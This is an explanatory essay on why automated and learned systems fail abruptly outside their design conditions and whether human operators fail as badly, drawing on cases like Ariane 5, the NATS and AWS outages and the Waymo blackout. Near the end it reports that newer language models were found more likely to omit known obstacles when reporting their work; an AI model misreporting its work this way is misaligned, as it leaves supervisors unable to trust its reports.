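# Brittleness of automated systems in unanticipated conditions, and whether human operators fail just as badly

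## What is brittleness, and what is the argument that people fail too?

Automation is a machine or program that carries out a task a person once did. It may follow fixed rules, as a thermostat does, or run on a model trained on data. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system while it works, as distinct from its designer, manager or regulator. Nuclear plants, airliners and missile defences all use both, which raises the question of who or what should have control when something unexpected happens. Those who favour the operator usually point to a weakness of automation that engineers call brittleness, and the usual reply is that operators have the same weakness.

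Every system works as intended over some range of conditions, called its competence envelope. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) gives the example of an alarm clock. Someone who wants to wake at 7 a.m. but sets the alarm for 7 p.m. will oversleep, because the clock follows its setting exactly. A friend asked to wake them at seven would probably realise they meant the morning. The same literalness makes the clock dependable when it is set correctly.

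An unanticipated condition is a situation that the designers did not foresee, or foresaw and wrongly ruled out. It need not be exotic. In 2007 eight F-22 fighter jets suffered a computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Everyone involved knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. (The story comes from a retired general's remarks on television, and the details vary: Scharre has every onboard computer shutting down, while Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, list navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications.)

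Familiar events can also combine in ways nobody planned for. According to Scharre, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could cope with an earthquake, a flood or a loss of power. In 2011 all three happened at once, when waves of more than 40 feet topped the plant's 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

### Brittle is not the same as unreliable

The standard definition of brittleness comes from the systems engineer David Woods, whose short 2016 guide *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* describes it as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past the edge of its envelope. Woods treats that edge as a transition zone, which can be sharp or blurred and can move over time. He calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its performance when a surprise pushes it to that edge. His example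 is an emergency room that draws on new resources and reorders its priorities after a mass-casualty event, so that care continues, though it may be more limited than usual.

Woods adds a second definition, meant for measurement. A system is saturated when responding to current demands has used up its capacity to adapt. It is brittle if it has too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. On this view, brittleness depends on how much capacity to adapt remains, and a record without failures is a poor guide to that.

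This is why a system can fail rarely and still be brittle. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all occasions falls outside the envelope, that the system fails with probability *a* inside it, and that it fails with probability *b* outside it. The overall chance of failure is then:

(1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × *b*

Suppose one machine fails at random on 1% of occasions, both inside and outside its envelope, so *a* and *b* are both 0.01. It is unreliable but not brittle. A second machine never fails inside its envelope and always fails outside it, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If only one occasion in 10,000 falls outside the envelope, the second machine's overall failure rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the first machine's, yet it is as brittle as a machine can be. Ordinary testing would measure *a* very well but provide almost no information about *b*, because it mostly samples ordinary conditions.

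Woods's definition of brittleness can apply to people and organisations as well as machines. One of his cases is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, in which an organisation under pressure to keep to its schedule discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries. Whether people are brittle is therefore an empirical question.

### In, on and out of the loop

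How much harm a failure does depends partly on what the operator is able to do about it. Scharre distinguishes the possible arrangements by what happens after the machine has acted:

- With a person in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval before it continues.
- With a person on the loop, the machine carries on unless the supervising operator steps in to halt it.
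- With the person out of the loop, nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time. A thermostat in an empty house works this way.

The harm a failure does depends partly on how long it takes someone to correct it. Scharre calls the harm a system could do in that time its damage potential. It rises with the hazard of the task and the speed of the machine, so a nominal right to intervene can be of little use. He describes the steering wheel in a self-driving car as "merely the illusion of control" when the car is travelling at motorway speed in dense traffic with an inattentive driver.

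"Out of the loop" has another meaning in research on operators. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which concerns ships that steer themselves, uses the phrase for a supervisor who has monitored passively and lost track of the situation. A person whose assigned role is on the loop can still be out of the loop in this sense.

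An operator can also be officially in control of a system without actually controlling it. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the operator of an American Patriot air-defence battery saw a false report of an incoming missile and brought the battery to "ready". The battery was in an automatic firing mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so switching it to "ready" made it fire. Its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

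### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

People fail in more than one way, and the usual classification comes from the psychologist James Reason. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) gives his definition of an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. Either the action departs from the plan or the plan itself is wrong.

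A slip is a visible departure from a sound plan, as when a doctor chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg. A lapse is an invisible departure, usually a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step in a procedure. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly, as when a doctor misdiagnoses a patient and so prescribes the wrong drug. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a paper on surgery, gives the example of a surgeon who continues to operate despite knowing that a glove has a hole, and describes almost all violations as well intended.

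These types occur in different conditions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that slips and lapses occur in familiar tasks that people do without much concentration, and that training cannot eliminate them. Mistakes tend to occur when a situation is new and unexpected, or when training was inadequate. People then often fall back on rules they remember from similar situations, and those rules may not fit. Pressing the wrong button on a routine shift is a human failure, but it isn't evidence of how people cope with surprise.

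HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) reports a widely repeated estimate that up to 80% of accidents are attributable, at least in part, to what people did or failed to do. The figure covers people at every stage from design to demolition. It also does not separate slips in routine work from misjudgements in unanticipated conditions, so it is limited evidence of how badly operators fail in those conditions.

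### The case for people

The argument for human control of dangerous systems runs as follows:

1. Automation fails outside its competence envelope, often abruptly.
2. People can adapt to conditions outside that envelope.
3. Therefore people should keep control of systems in which such a failure would be disastrous.

Horowitz and colleagues, writing about nuclear weapons, support the first two steps. They say automation is often brittle and less able than people to react to events in their broader context. By automation they mostly mean systems that follow if-then rules that experts wrote by hand. Such systems can improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in novel ones, because they have only the rules they were given.

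The best-known example of brittleness dates from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a first strike of only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. The case shows that a person can weigh context the software lacked, but it was a close call, as Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

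*Human error* (Reason, 2000) offers broader support for the second premise. It discusses organisations that run hazardous operations with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These organisations treat people's adjustments to changing events as one of their most important safeguards. Such adjustments are easy to overlook because when they succeed, there is nothing to investigate.

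Horowitz and colleagues credit automation with making nuclear plants and airliners safer and more reliable. They expect that good uses of it in nuclear operations could reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide, and they do not conclude that less automation is always safer. They also warn that human supervisors fail. Army investigators found that automation bias, the tendency to surrender one's judgement to a machine, contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Operators who rely on automation can also lose the skills they need to take over from it.

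Those warnings show that the short form of the argument leaves out a premise. It relies on people's general ability to adapt, but the particular operator on duty must also have the attention, practice and time to do so.

### The parity argument

The parity argument is an objection to the second premise. Its proponents accept that automation is brittle but argue that this is no reason to prefer people, because people fail just as badly in unanticipated conditions. They usually cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

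*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, comes close to this position. It argues that neither AI nor human judgement is sufficient alone when events are unexpected enough. AI may fail when events exceed its modelled assumptions, while stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade human decisions. However, the paper reaches a different conclusion and recommends hybrid systems that can switch between modes of control.

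Reason also makes two observations that support the argument that people fail too. The best people often make the worst mistakes, and the same circumstances can provoke similar errors whoever is involved. The second is a bigger problem for defenders of human control. If the situation produces the error, a more talented operator may not help, and a second operator with the same training may go wrong in the same way.

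"Just as badly" could mean *as often*, so that people mishandle as large a share of unanticipated conditions as automation does. In the notation above, *b* would be the same for both. This is hard to test because it is hard to count the unanticipated conditions that arise. In the Iraq invasion, the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the two shootdowns were a minute fraction of the millions of occasions on which a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft. Neither the number of engagements nor the number of possible observations is a count of unanticipated conditions.

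"Just as badly" could also mean *as severely*, with each failure doing as much harm. Scharre accepts that operators' errors contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but notes that operators also halted the batteries once they saw that something was wrong. A fully autonomous version, he argues, could have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of ammunition, and every identical unit would probably have had the same software flaw. His scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how a machine could fail no more often than people do and still cause much greater losses.

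"Just as badly" could also mean *as abruptly*. Colleagues have a chance to notice and step in when an operator's decisions get steadily worse over an hour, but not when a system goes from normal performance to none in a second. Woods defines brittleness by this rapid fall in performance, so someone could concede that people fail as often and as severely as machines and still deny that people are brittle.

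The more modest of two conclusions people draw from the parity argument is that human presence alone does not make a system safe. HSE similarly advises companies not to treat operators as superhuman, or assume that one will always be present, detect the problem and act at once. Horowitz and colleagues call human-machine teaming "no panacea". A supporter of human control can accept this and ask for better training, clearer displays and more time to intervene.

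The ambitious conclusion, that automation should replace people, needs further premises. One argument for it is that if *b* is equal for people and machines, whichever has the lower *a* fails less often overall, and in predictable settings that will often be the machine. But a lower failure rate means less harm only if the failures are comparably severe.

The arithmetic also rests on an assumption that Scharre rejects, that one must choose between the person and the machine. Two inspectors who each miss one fault in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are independent, so the fact that both are equally fallible is not in itself a reason to dismiss either. But independence is hard to achieve. An operator who accepts whatever the machine reports will miss the same faults as the machine, and Army investigators described the Patriot community of 2003 as "trusting the system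 without question".

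## Why does automation that works in expected cases fail so suddenly outside them?

Much of the automation in power plants, aircraft and rockets runs on hand-written rules, such as one that closes a valve if a reading passes a limit. Several mechanisms can make such automation collapse suddenly at the edge of its competence envelope. (Models trained on data also fail at their edges, though partly for other reasons.)

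### Too many combinations to list

A designer can only write a rule for a case that somebody has thought of. Designers can consider each condition separately, but not every combination, because each extra two-state condition doubles the number of combinations. A system that depends on 20 such conditions, such as whether a valve is open or shut, has about a million combinations, and a test rig that tried one every second would finish in about 12 days. With 40 conditions there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the same rig would need roughly 35,000 years. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states and combinations of states to test them all.

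Designers don't need a separate rule for every combination of conditions. A rule that opens a relief valve whenever pressure is too high applies whatever the other conditions are. But this only works if the designer is right about which conditions affect each other.

NATS, the company that provides most of Britain's air traffic control, used a program to translate incoming flight plans into a format its older systems could read. The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without causing a delay. On 28 August 2023, it received a plan with six attributes that it could not handle in combination, causing an air traffic failure. If any one of the six had been missing, the plan would have gone through normally.

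The Independent reported that part of the trouble was that two waypoints on the route shared the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. The program worked out a route that left British airspace before entering it, treated this as a critical error and shut itself down. The backup then received the same plan and failed too, less than 20 seconds after the sequence began. An independent review found that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, according to About Manchester.

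A combination of common attributes can be rare. Six independent attributes that each appear in one of every 16 flight plans would all appear together in about one of every 17 million. The real attributes were probably neither independent nor equally common, but the example shows how they could go five years without coinciding.

The manufacturer had also inadvertently left out of the code some logic that NATS had asked for and that would have dealt with the plan. The formal tests did not reveal the omission because nobody had thought to test that combination.

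### Assumptions that stop being true

Every rule rests on assumptions about the world, and a program checks an assumption only if someone has written a check for it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 about the danger of literal-minded machines. Woods (2025) explains in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* that such a machine does what would be right if its model of the world were accurate, but cannot detect when the model no longer fits.

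Even a check can go out of date. In October 2025 a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, failed after its automation deleted the addresses of one of its own databases. Other programs find that database through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. One AWS component produces plans for the directory, and three independent copies of another component, called the Enactor, apply them. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives this sequence:

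1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began to apply it, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up routine that deletes old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was no longer valid, but it did not repeat the check.
4. The clean-up routine deleted the old plan, and with it every address for the database in that region.

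The deletion also left the directory in an inconsistent state that blocked further automatic updates. Engineers had to intervene by hand and took just over two and a half hours to restore all the addresses.

The rule that only newer plans should replace older ones was sensible, but it depended on plans never taking very long to apply, and it failed when one did. The clean-up routine checked only the plan's age. A person could also have worked from an out-of-date list, but they might have noticed that the last step would delete every address for a live service.

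### How automatic control hides a growing fault

Some failures seem sudden because nobody could see them building up. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. The controller corrects each small change as it occurs, so the trend does not become apparent until it is beyond control.

Consider a tank with a leak that starts at nothing and grows steadily by 1 litre a minute every hour. An automatic pump keeps the tank full and can replace up to 10 litres a minute. For the first ten hours the pump keeps pace and the level reads normal. After that the leak outruns the pump, by 1 litre a minute after one further hour, 2 litres a minute after two, and so on. The total loss *s* hours after the pump reaches its limit is:

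60 × *s*² / 2 = 30*s*² litres

| Hours since the leak began | Leak (litres a minute) | Pump output (litres a minute) | Total lost from the tank (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 30 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 750 |

Without the pump, an operator watching the tank's level would have seen it lose its first 30 litres within an hour, when the leak was 1 litre a minute. The pump delays that drop by ten hours, and by then the leak has grown to 11 litres a minute.

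The pump is still worth having, because it would have kept the tank full indefinitely if the leak had stopped growing at 8 litres a minute. The problem is that the operator isn't watching the pump's output, which would have revealed the leak in the first hour and shown after five hours that half the pump's capacity was already in use. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movement in the variables, so that a trend like this one can raise an alarm.

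Woods calls this kind of breakdown decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to respond as disturbances grow and cascade. In his terms, the pump is saturated after ten hours. The level gauge reads the same at hour one and hour nine, although the pump has much less capacity left at hour nine.

Woods's 2025 presentation summarises a study in which Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that automation can obscure the misbehaviour of other automation, and that when one automated system compensates for another's misbehaviour, the aircraft can end up in an unusual state from which the crew finds it even harder to recover. Because something had gone wrong in every case, the study can't be used to estimate how often such compensation prevents trouble.

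The AWS outage also included a saturation failure. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers keeps a temporary record, called a lease, for each one, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the system ran at capacity without making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. They restored the leases about three hours after the addresses were back.

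### Woods's other patterns of breakdown

*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, describes three patterns, including decompensation and working at cross-purposes. In the second, each part of a system does something that makes sense locally, but the combined result harms the whole. The two Enactors fit this description. One was applying a plan while the other was deleting old plans, and together they emptied the directory.

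The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated approaches, when a system keeps relying on what worked in the past after conditions have changed. Rule-based automation does this by default, since its rules stay the same until somebody rewrites them.

Woods also applies all three patterns to organisations of people. A fire service can run out of crews just as the pump ran out of capacity. Hospital units that adapt to avoid overload can reduce other units' ability to cope. The managers of the space shuttle *Columbia*, who discounted evidence of danger, were stuck in an outdated approach.

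So these patterns do not, by themselves, give a reason to prefer people to machines. Woods does think that certain skills reduce the risk: anticipating bottlenecks, coordinating across roles and revising assumptions before a failure forces people to. People can have these skills even if nobody foresaw the particular emergency, but the *Columbia* case shows that they do not always use them.

### The loss of Ariane 5 flight 501

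On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by Jacques-Louis Lions, the chairman of the independent inquiry, is the most detailed public account.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Engineers had taken the software almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

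The software included a routine for aligning the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

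The failure then unfolded as follows:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. This produced a much larger value for one of the routine's internal variables, called horizontal bias.
2. The software tried to convert that value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. A signed 16-bit number cannot be larger than 32,767, and the value was too big to fit.
3. The conversion caused an error. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error, so the backup shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
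4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data as it failed. The rocket's main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply against the airflow that it began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The break-up came a little over two seconds after the first unit failed. The conversion worked perfectly for values up to 32,767 and not at all above that, so there was no gradual decline that anyone could have noticed.

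The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. This reasoning was correct for horizontal bias, one of the three, on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on Ariane 5's. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

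The shutdown rule was also based on the assumption that an error meant a random hardware fault in one unit. In that case it makes sense to turn off the faulty unit and use the other. But both of Ariane's units had the same design error and received the same motion, so they failed at once for the same reason, and the backup offered no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Lions points out that the rule switched off two units whose hardware was still healthy.

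It did so because of a calculation that had no use after lift-off. If the units had ignored the error and kept sending their best estimates, the flight might have survived.

### The F-22 at the date line

The F-22's computer failure in February 2007 was less costly, and there is much less public evidence about it. The fighters were flying from Hawaii to Okinawa on their first overseas deployment. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), several pilots tried to reboot their systems without success, and the jets returned to Hawaii with the help of their refuelling tankers.

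Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reproduces a television interview in which retired general Don Shepperd described the failure. He said the pilots had also lost their attitude reference, which shows how an aircraft is tilted, and could have been in real trouble if the weather had been bad or they had become separated from the tankers. He said the fix took 48 hours.

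The Honolulu Advertiser reports that six jets were involved, Scharre says eight and FlightGlobal says 12. The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. In *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, Major Dani Johnson, an Air Force public affairs officer, mentions only a software issue affecting the navigation system. When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force declined to discuss specific systems or locations.

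iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests that the problem was the change in longitude at the International Date Line, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, rather than the change of date. The Air Force has not confirmed this explanation. If a program stores western longitudes as negative numbers, the figure jumps by almost 360 when the aircraft moves only a hundredth of a degree. Code that assumes longitude changes smoothly would fail there but work everywhere else on Earth.

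### Do more tests or more rules cure brittleness?

Better testing would probably have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. The engineers knew the planned trajectory and could have run a ground test with simulated signals from it, but nobody did. Lions concludes that this test would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident did reproduce it. The team had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it considered them already qualified.

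Scharre reports that NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero through very thorough checking, but this took teams of engineers, and the software had only about 500,000 lines of code. He cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines for the software industry on average, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower range would leave it with between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though many of those might never matter.

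But testing can cover only the conditions someone has decided to test. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's statement on the accident, notes that the programme's tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections, yet this fault still got through. A rule written after a failure has a similar limit. Within about three weeks, NATS changed its software so that the same six attributes could not stop it again, but that change does not protect against the next unforeseen combination. NATS accepts that it cannot foresee and test every scenario, and most of its recommendations concern procedures for a wider range of incidents.

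More tests and rules reduce *p*, the fraction of occasions that fall outside the envelope, but not necessarily *b*, the chance that the system fails on those occasions. Reducing *p* is still worthwhile, and may be enough for some systems. However, Scharre argues that the extra complexity needed to handle more situations also makes it harder for operators to predict where the system will fail.

New safety rules can also fail when a fault takes a form their designers didn't plan for. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system stopped responding successfully. During the outage, the system did respond, but with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

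Woods argues in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that every system has limits, because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. He says that since 1987 people have played down his warnings about brittleness by claiming the next technical advance would overcome it, but systems have continued to collapse. He also argues that automated systems are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often than they otherwise would because people fill the gaps.

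Every system almost certainly has limits, but this doesn't tell us how often a given system will reach them or how badly it will perform when it does. Woods's examples are mostly collapses, so they are poor evidence on either point. A system that is pushed past its limits once in a thousand years may be acceptable even if it then fails completely.

Designers can also limit the damage from a failure without predicting its cause. The Lions report recommends that sensors should never stop sending their best available data, and that engineers should, where feasible, confine an error to the task in which it occurs. ESA adopted a version of the first proposal and said that a fault would no longer shut down the processor. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic across servers. After its outage, it decided to limit how much capacity one of these load balancers could remove when health checks fail.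 That limit should reduce the damage even if the checks fail for a new reason.

Continuing to run after an error is not always safer than shutting down, though. NATS's program shut down to avoid sending unreliable information to air traffic controllers. Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, though much more slowly, and NATS reports no safety incidents. Ariane 5 had nothing to fall back on once both units had stopped.

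Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gradually, because a gradual decline is harder for an operator to detect. This is good advice where someone can take over in time, but she doubts that operators who have spent months watching a reliable machine will be ready to.

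## Do systems that learn fail at the edges in the same way?

The Ariane 5 and NATS failures came from rules that engineers wrote, and investigators could later identify the faulty conversion or the missing logic. Many newer systems, such as those that recognise objects in photographs or answer questions in plain language, learn from examples instead. They also fail at the edges of their competence envelopes, but those edges are harder to find. Their failures also often look like ordinary answers.

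### How training sets the envelope

A learned model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one to classify images, engineers give it photographs with the correct labels. The formula produces a label for each photograph, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the formula labels most of the photographs correctly. The engineers then measure its accuracy on a test set of photographs they kept out of training.

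No one writes down the conditions in which a learned model works. An engineer who knew Ariane 5's trajectory could have checked it against the limit of the faulty conversion. But a learned model's limits depend on all its parameters together, often millions or billions, few of which mean anything on their own. Engineers can try the model on any photograph, but this doesn't tell them how far its good performance extends.

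Systems that learn usually start to fail when the conditions of use differ from those in the training data, which engineers call distribution shift. The shift can introduce something new, such as an animal that wasn't in the training data. It can also change how often familiar things appear, which is easier to overlook.

The Patriot air-defence system ran mostly on written rules, but its record in Iraq in 2003 shows why the ratio of missile attacks to friendly flights matters. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, American forces deployed the batteries expecting heavy missile attacks. In the first 30 days, there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

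Suppose a battery recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile (these rates are invented). Among 1,000 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, it would raise about 990 correct alarms and probably no false ones, so its crew would have good reason to trust it. Among nine missiles and 41,000 aircraft, it would raise about nine correct alarms and four false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be wrong, although its error rates have not changed.

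More training data helps only if it resembles the conditions of use. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that real battlefields will always vary more than the limited sample of data engineers use to build and test an autonomous weapon.

### Cows on a beach

A model can also do well in training for the wrong reason. In shortcut learning, it relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Imagine a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, and suppose that half its photographs show each animal. In 95% of them, the cow is on grass or the camel is on sand. The animal's outline also identifies it correctly in 95% of photographs, and the two clues go wrong independently of each other. Training could then produce any of these models:

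- The background model calls every animal on grass a cow and every animal on sand a camel.
- The shape model uses only the outline.
- The combined model gives the two clues equal weight and picks at random when they disagree.

All three score 95% on a test set with the same mix of photographs. For the combined model, both clues are right 90.25% of the time. They disagree 9.5% of the time, and a random guess is right in half of those cases, which adds 4.75 percentage points.

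The three models come apart when the mix changes. In the last row of this table, every photograph shows a cow on a beach.

| Share of photographs with a misleading background | Background model | Shape model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the test set) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 72.5% |
| 100% (cows on a beach) | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |

This is underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score do not determine which of several very different models the engineers will get. The outcome may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) described the problem in an earlier generation of models.

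The test set contains the evidence needed to spot the shortcut. Of its 10,000 photographs, 500 would have a misleading background. The background model gets all 500 wrong, whereas the shape model gets about 475 right. Scoring those photographs separately would show the difference, but testers would first have to think of sorting by background, without knowing in advance whether the cause was the background, the lighting, the camera or the time of year. Testers of hand-written rules have the same difficulty.

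The table also shows that a learned model's decline can look gradual or sudden. The background model gets every photograph with a misleading background wrong, so its average accuracy falls steadily as such photographs become more common. A farmer who photographs one cow by the sea each month would hardly notice the errors, but moving the whole herd to the coast would make the model's accuracy collapse in a day.

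### Why a confident error is worse than a visible stop

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. With two possible labels, the usual method gives each label a score and calculates the confidence in the higher-scoring one as:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

Here *d* is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 3 gives a confidence of about 95%, and a gap of 6 gives about 99.8%. The formula doesn't measure whether the photograph resembles anything in the training data. A model with only the labels "cow" and "camel" has to divide 100% between them even if the photograph shows a tractor, and it may well put nearly all of it on one.

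Suppose a supervisor checks every low-confidence answer and corrects the mistakes. On the beach, the background model gives each cow a 95% chance of being a camel, because 95% of the animals on sand in training were camels. The supervisor therefore checks none of its answers, and they all stay wrong. With the combined model, the background and outline point to different animals for 95% of the cows. The model is only 50% confident about those, so the supervisor checks and corrects them. The other 5% have misleading outlines as well, so the model is 99.7% confident that they are camels, and the supervisor doesn't check them. The combined model is right less than half the time on its own, but 95% of the time with this supervisor.

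If a system is given 1,000 cases and visibly stops on the 20 it cannot do, its supervisor needs to examine only those 20. If it gives confident wrong answers to them instead, the supervisor has to examine all 1,000 to find the errors, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the task. Meanwhile, the wrong answers take effect. In Scharre's terms, the damage potential is greater because correction takes longer.

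Woods calls this danger "strong and wrong", and argues that the consequences of a machine's misbehaviour grow as people give it more authority. He also reports a study in which AI help had mixed effects as problem difficulty varied. The AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of person and machine, so a supervisor can't assume that an explanation will expose a bad answer.

Current language models raise a similar problem when they report on their own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety document that OpenAI published with those two models. OpenAI found that they did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A supervisor who relies on a report that leaves out obstacles may have no reason to look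 further, even though the model is otherwise an improvement.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 electricity customers were affected at one point. It also described cars that froze mid-ride and videos of several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

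Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. These requests go to the company's fleet response team, according to O'Kane (2025), in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*. Waymo reports that the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and that the delays added to the congestion.

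On this account, the rule for dark signals worked and the confirmation system failed. The remote staff made no reported error of judgement, but the software sent them more requests than they could answer. It would therefore be misleading to blame the staff alone or to excuse the software. The company had decided both when a car should request confirmation and how much capacity there was to reply.

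The account comes from the company whose cars stalled, and it omits the number of requests, the length of the delays and the number of stalled cars. It also omits how many of the 7,000 crossings followed a confirmation, so the total is weak evidence of what the software could have done alone.

Such a system can work for years and then fail when requests arrive faster than the team can answer them. Suppose the team can answer 20 requests a minute. Nobody waits long if 5 arrive each minute, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait 15 minutes. Waymo says its procedure had been effective in smaller outages. As with the pump that hid the leak, good performance below the limit gave little warning of what would happen above it.

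Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, but its procedure could not handle so many of them at once. Asking a person for help is a sensible safeguard when one car has a problem. In a blackout, the safeguard suffers a common-cause failure, because all the cars have the same problem at once and requests for help peak when each car most needs a quick answer.

The cars at least failed visibly. People nearby could see that they had stopped, and Waymo could suspend the service, order the fleet to pull over and return the cars to their depots in waves. But stopping is not always safe, because a stationary car can block an ambulance. Waymo has since begun to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they will cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should lead to fewer requests and fewer blocked streets, but it also makes it less likely that, when a car has misjudged a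 junction, a person will check the decision before the car acts. Waymo cites more than 100 million driverless miles to support its general safety record, but that total is weak evidence of how the cars perform in a citywide blackout.

People had trouble too. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself, and police officers had to direct traffic at junctions by hand. The episode is poor evidence that human drivers would have kept the city moving, but it does show that people stepped in with a method that didn't depend on the lights.

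### Scores on unfamiliar problems have risen quickly

Some critics have argued that learned systems can only recombine what was in their training data. ARC Prize, a foundation, publishes AI tests designed to examine this. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games.

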